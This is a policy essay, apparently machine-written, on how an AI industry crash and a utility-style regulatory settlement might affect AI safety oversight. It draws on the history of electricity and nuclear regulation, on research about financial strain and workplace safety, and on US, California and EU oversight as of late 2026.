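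Either way, the government would profit from companies it was supposed to regulate. Insull hoped that selling stock to customers would win political protection, and a public fund could do the same for the AI industry on a much larger scale. If every citizen received a dividend from OpenAI, a rule that cut its profits would also cut the dividend.

### Bankruptcy without a new law

If Congress passed nothing, bankruptcy courts would settle most of the aftermath of a crash. A company that can't pay its debts can ask a court to hold off its creditors while it reorganises or sells its assets. This requires no new law, so it is the most likely outcome unless a crash is bad enough to frighten Congress into acting.

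If a data centre cost $10 billion, including $8 billion of loans, and a court sells it for $4 billion, the shareholders lose their $2 billion and the lenders recover half their money. The new owner can charge much less than rivals who paid full price for the same equipment, because it has only $4 billion to recover. Some of those rivals may fail in turn and have their own data centres auctioned.

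The largest cloud companies would be strong bidders because they have cash, customers and engineers who could run the machines immediately. Ramzanali puts the hyperscalers' cash and liquid assets at more than $350 billion. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google each gained 3 points of cloud market share from failed rivals, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from about 1,300 to about 1,700, just below the "highly concentrated" level.

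The same might happen to failed developers. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are among OpenAI's largest investors and suppliers, and all three have also invested in Anthropic, as has Google. These investors know the developers well and would lose both an investment and a customer if one closed. A crash could therefore leave models and data centres under common ownership more often than before, which Ramzanali wants to prevent.

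The antitrust agencies could sue to stop a purchase, but they have traditionally been more lenient when the company for sale would otherwise close. Lenders could also keep the chips and hire someone else to run them, which would leave more suppliers in the market.

The reorganisation of Insull's companies under ordinary law lasted until 1946, so Congress had time to change who could own the power companies. After an AI crash, judges would have to sell chips within months, before they went out of date. By the time Congress held hearings on a break-up law, the largest cloud companies might already own most of what was left.

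## What would such a settlement mean for safety oversight?

A settlement like the one in 1935 would do little for AI safety unless Congress included safety rules in it. The 1935 laws dealt with securities, wholesale prices and the ownership of power companies. The rules that prevented electrical fires and deaths came mostly from insurers and engineers, and governments tightened them after accidents.

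Utility regulation could still strengthen safety oversight, in which outsiders with the power to demand changes check whether AI models are safe to train, use and release. Officials would see more of what the companies do and might be able to withdraw a licence. But a crash could lead developers to cut their own safety work long before Congress passed a law.

### Who made electricity safe

Insurers acted early on electrical safety because they paid for the fires. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, issued rules for electric wiring, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened a testing laboratory in Chicago in 1894 with insurers' support. The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories, published a list of approved devices in 1898. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers agreed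 on a National Electrical Code in 1897, which many cities later made part of their building laws.

City governments acted on electrical safety after people died. In 1889, New York's mayor responded to several deaths from overhead wires by sending workers to cut down dangerous lines, and many streets went back to gaslight for a time. Edison, whose stations used direct current, took the opportunity to call for a ban on alternating current, which his rivals sold. Burying or insulating high-voltage lines was a better remedy, whichever type of current they carried.

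State commissions began regulating safety later and relied on outside expertise. Many adopted the National Electrical Safety Code, a set of rules for power lines and stations that the federal Bureau of Standards began writing in 1913.

Insurance would probably work less well for AI than it did for fire. A fire insurer could compare thousands of similar buildings, and each fire did limited damage. Insurers have no comparable record of AI models helping people attack power grids, and a single attack could cost more than insurers could pay. They could more easily price common, smaller harms, such as leaks of customers' data.

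### How nuclear power divided the work

Nuclear power needed a safety regulator from the start, but for two decades that regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, also had the job of promoting the industry. Congress separated the two roles in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development of the technology to another agency (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). Rapid change in the industry and a series of accidents then overwhelmed the new commission's staff. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission licensed new plants more slowly.

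The accident at Three Mile Island led to more rules and stricter enforcement, until a Republican Congress pushed back in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Coffee found a similar cycle in financial regulation, though that one began with a crash.

The states kept control of the economics of nuclear power. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The power company Pacific Gas and Electric argued that this was a safety rule, which only the federal government could make. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the California law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices accepted that the state's concern was cost, since a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to close and leave customers to pay for it.

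A similar division for AI would keep the agency that evaluates models out of arguments about price. It would also leave the states some indirect influence, since their utility commissions already set the terms on which data centres buy electricity.

### Does profit regulation make companies safer?

The best evidence on this comes from nuclear plants that left price regulation. When states opened power generation to competition around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. The new owners' income depended on wholesale market prices, and critics feared they would cut spending on safety.

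Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at reactors that stayed under price regulation. After the sales, the independent producers had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Her estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

She attributes the result to the cost of a shutdown. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor's power sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, and fuel and other running costs come to $10. Closing the reactor for a week would lose 168,000 megawatt-hours of sales and about $5 million of profit. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, so it had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

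Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the figures on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement after correcting several problems with the data and methods. The improvement was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is therefore weak, but there is no sign in these studies that ending price regulation made them more dangerous.

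Hausman adds that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an unsafe plant could keep earning money until something went badly wrong. Likewise, an AI model may earn as much with a hidden fault as without it. She also warns that her data can't measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

The experience of a regulator's staff matters too. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the nuclear commission tended to send its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. The gain is small, but they estimate that it avoids about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue across the industry.

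### What financial trouble does to safety

Companies short of money tend to have more accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year was higher by about 5.6 per cent of the average rate.

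Debt may not have caused those injuries, because companies with dangerous machinery can also borrow more against it. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. These were a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the 2007–08 financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced the injury rate by roughly 8 to 12 per cent.

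Safety may be easy to cut because its benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure. Investigators partly blamed cost-cutting for the 2005 explosion that killed fifteen workers at BP's Texas City refinery, because the company had decided not to replace a worn valve.

In an earlier study, Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company can save money in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule. A struggling AI developer could do the same by publishing every document the law requires while dropping voluntary tests.

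Lenders can add to the pressure. A covenant is a promise in a loan contract, such as keeping debt below a certain level, and breaking it gives the lender more control over the borrower. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries rise after a breach because lenders push companies to cut costs.

Booms can also be dangerous. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that a jump in metal prices substantially increased injuries and violations at American metal mines. Higher prices gave the mines more money for safety, but also made it more expensive to stop digging. When mines received more cash without a better price for each extra tonne, injuries fell.

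AI developers face the same choice over their chips. Suppose a safety test needs a million hours of chip time. In a boom, running the test might mean giving up $8 million in sales. After a crash, the time might be worth only $2 million, but the developer might not have $2 million to spare. A crash could therefore make safety tests cheaper for companies that still have money, while companies that don't might stop testing.

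Nobody has measured how financial trouble affects safety work at AI companies. Workplace injuries are an imperfect comparison because they are visible and soon cost the employer money. The benefits of testing a model for rare and severe dangers are harder to see, so an AI company in financial trouble might cut that testing even sooner than other employers cut workplace safety.

### AI oversight in December 2026

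The United States has no general law under which a federal agency must approve an AI model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary system for the most capable models:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
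2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.

The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the courts would quickly have stopped a president from imposing licensing without support from an existing or new law.

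Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models entirely and restored them on 1 July. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and waited for official approval before a wider launch.

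Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been justified. But he objects that a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a rival's. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy".

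Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but kept it secret, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in October that outsiders still did not know exactly which models it covered. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models.

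California and the European Union have binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can seek fines, but it does not approve models. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has delayed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

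| | US federal framework | California's law | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it binding? | Not on paper | Yes | Yes |
| What do developers do? | Offer early access for cyber tests | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Test models, reduce risks and report incidents |
| Can officials stop a model? | Not under the framework, but they have used export controls | No | Yes, within the EU |
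| Does it cover open-weight models? | No, according to press reports | Yes, if a large developer trained them | Yes, if they are among the most capable |

Congress has debated AI safety but has not passed a general law on it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. In exchange, it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years.

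House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Members had introduced dozens of other AI bills by September (Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but the only one Congress seemed likely to pass before the November elections was a weak measure on electricity costs (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

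### What utility regulation could add

Such a settlement could help safety by letting companies recover the cost of safety work through their prices. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on running costs and another $1 billion on safety tests. A rival that skips the tests can charge about 5 per cent less. If a commission set both companies' prices, it could count the $1 billion as an operating cost for any company that did the tests, and customers would pay it.

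But a company under rate-of-return regulation keeps any savings until the next price review, so it profits if it spends less on safety than it collected for it. In 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. An audit for the state commission later found that the company had spent less on its gas system than it had collected for that purpose. A commission can prevent this by ordering the company to return unspent safety money to customers. Such remedies would not help much with AI unless a regulator set developers' prices. That would be difficult, and Ramzanali's plan does not include it.

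Access to books and records, which the 1935 Act gave federal officials, is a more realistic gain. For AI, the most useful records would show how much chip time each project used. An inspector could use them to check whether a developer had run the tests it described, or to notice a large training run it hadn't mentioned. The records could also show how much a company relied on unreleased models for its own work. They would not show whether a model was safe, so the agency would still need people who could test it.

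If developers needed a licence, officials could withdraw it. Hausman's explanation is that the threat of closure makes safety profitable, and a developer that could lose its best-selling model for a month would have a similar reason to test it carefully. However, utility law is mainly designed to keep the service running, and a state commission can't easily shut down the only electric company in town, whatever it has done wrong. Most AI customers could switch to another model for a while, so a licence would be easier to suspend in a market with several developers than in one with a protected monopoly.

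The identity checks that Ramzanali wants cloud companies to make would also help with safety. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is renting and for how long. If it also knew who the customer was, it could report unusually large training runs to a regulator. Customers could avoid this by splitting the work between several providers, buying their own chips or renting abroad. The checks would work best if providers shared their records with one agency and other countries adopted similar rules.

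Regulation might also make companies hurry less. If a developer's lead lasts about six months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, two months of extra testing would use up a third of it. A rule that required every developer to spend the same two months testing would leave the leader about as far ahead, though it would not slow a foreign rival. Schneier and Sanders think public ownership would go further, because the government could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. They also want the laboratories to make useful products instead of trying to replace people with artificial general intelligence.

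### What it could make worse

An agency responsible for both price and safety could neglect safety, because customers notice high prices and interruptions at once but don't see the dangers that inspectors prevent. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict until 1974. Ramzanali's proposed agency would deal with privacy, competition and transparency, and he does not list safety among its tasks. If Congress followed his plan closely, it might consider AI regulated while nobody had the job of checking whether the models were dangerous.

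The companies could also influence the agency, as power companies influenced some state commissions. Safety regulation gives them the extra argument that only large companies are responsible enough to train advanced models. Edison's campaign against alternating current shows how a company can use a real danger against its competitors.

However, protecting the leading companies can sometimes help safety. An agency can inspect four developers more thoroughly than forty, and the four may have more to lose from an accident. The danger is that officials come to depend on a company too much to close it, as they do with an electric company.

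Open-weight models are harder to regulate because no agency can take back a model once its developer has published it. OpenRouter's traffic has shifted away from the leading closed models, but this overstates the safety problem, since the most capable models, which pose the greatest risks, are still closed. If open models match them within months, however, the main benefit of a licence is time to repair software and prepare defences. The decision to exempt open models from the federal framework is therefore hard to defend on safety grounds, although a rule for American developers would still not cover foreign ones.

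A crash could do harm before any new law passed. Ramzanali expects struggling companies to lay off workers and cut research that doesn't bring in revenue, which could well include safety research. Bankruptcy courts try to get a good price for creditors, and a buyer of a failed developer's models would not automatically have to keep the developer's safety promises. The models' weights, the numbers learned in training, would be at particular risk if the people who guarded them had already left.

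Cheap chips could also spread the problem. If data centres sold for 40 per cent of what they cost to build, as in the earlier example, many more companies could afford to train advanced models, and some of them would have no safety staff.

The effects would depend on which of the proposed settlements followed the crash. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Settlement | Possible gain for safety | Possible harm to safety |
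| --- | --- | --- |
| Split models from data centres | Independent cloud companies check customers and subsidise fewer training runs | Developers have less money for tests |
| Public cloud | Outside researchers get chips to test models | Little change at private developers |
| Nationalised developers | The government can see and stop training runs | The owner is also the inspector, and experts may leave |
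| No rescues | Lenders are more careful, so companies grow more slowly | Failures are sudden, with little time to secure models |
| Government shares | Officials may get information as shareholders | The government profits from a quick release |
| Ordinary bankruptcy | Large buyers may already have safety staff | Weights go to the highest bidder |

Nationalisation would change safety oversight the most, for better or worse. The government would no longer need licensing or inspections to find out what a developer was doing. But it would also want results from its own laboratory, so it would need a separate inspector with the power to overrule it. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress for this, although Congress has few technical staff of its own.

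### How fast Congress would have to move

The federal inquiry into utilities took seven years, and the holding companies operated much the same way at the end as at the start. AI changes much faster. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

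The table shows how far time horizons would grow during some earlier government responses if they kept doubling at this rate.

| Response | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for designing the 2026 federal framework | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron's bankruptcy | 8 months | Nearly 5 times |
| Dodd-Frank Act after the bank Lehman Brothers failed | 22 months | About 70 times |
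| Federal inquiry into utilities | 84 months | About 10 million times |

This trend is very unlikely to last seven years, so the last figure shows only that nobody can plan that far ahead on it. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they don't measure everything that could make a model dangerous. A crash would probably slow progress by reducing spending on chips. But even if the pace halved, time horizons would still grow about eightfold in the 22 months Congress took to pass Dodd-Frank.

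Regular inspections have the same problem. At the present rate, time horizons would more than triple in the six months between the audits in the Great American AI Act. Audits would be more useful if they took place whenever a developer finished training a much more capable model, including one it planned to use only internally.

### What Congress could draft before a crash

After an AI crash, lawmakers would find many proposals about debt and ownership. As in 2002, they would probably draw on whatever was available, so they would be more likely to address safety if someone had already drafted safety provisions.

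Incident reporting is the easiest place to begin. LawAI, a legal research group, wants companies to report serious incidents to the government, which would have the power to investigate them and a plan for responding. It argues that voluntary reports have been insufficient, and wants officials to know more about how companies use models internally. None of this requires an agency to set prices or decide in advance whether a model is safe, and it would be useful whether or not a crash came.

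A temporary power to stop a dangerous model would need more careful drafting. Conner suggests that the government should have to disclose its reasons, companies should be able to challenge the decision in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. He sees two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. Such a law would replace the improvised use of export controls. It would need short deadlines, because a year-long court case could outlast a model's commercial life.

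Lawmakers could also decide what happens to a failed developer's models. Bankruptcy law already protects customers' personal data in some sales by letting a court appoint an independent ombudsman to report on their privacy, as one did in 2025 when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt. Congress could create a similar post for advanced AI models and require the buyer to take over the seller's safety duties. That requirement would close a possible gap in California's law, which covers companies that train frontier models and might not cover a company that only bought a finished one.

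Somebody would also have to pay to guard the weights during the bankruptcy. Nuclear plant owners must set aside money to dismantle their reactors, so that it is available even if the plant stops earning. A developer could likewise keep a reserve for security and essential safety staff. If those cost $10 million a month, $120 million would last a year. The developer would have to build up the reserve during the boom, since it could hardly do so after lenders had lost confidence.

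Compulsory insurance would deal with a different problem, which is that a developer has too little reason to prevent damage it could not pay for. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of assets, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its model will cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million. It would not spend $50 million to remove the danger, although society would gain if it did. If a crash cut the developer's assets to $500 million, its expected loss would fall to $5 million, and it would have even less reason to act. Economists call this the "judgment-proof problem", according to the American Economic Association.

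In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas companies to insure against damage they couldn't pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small companies then did much less environmental harm and produced less. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. This is good evidence that making companies answerable for damage changes their behaviour. But Texas insurers could judge a driller by its safety history, while AI insurers would have little history to go on, so a requirement for AI developers would probably have to start with a moderate amount of coverage. It might also help the largest developers, which could buy insurance more cheaply than a start-up.

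Any of these measures would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will want strict rules and the White House will resist them. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, hopes this will produce a light law that deals with the main concerns. Incident reports and rules for the sale of models might be narrow enough to pass on those terms. A power to stop models would be harder to agree on, because the administration can already use export controls without giving companies the same protections.
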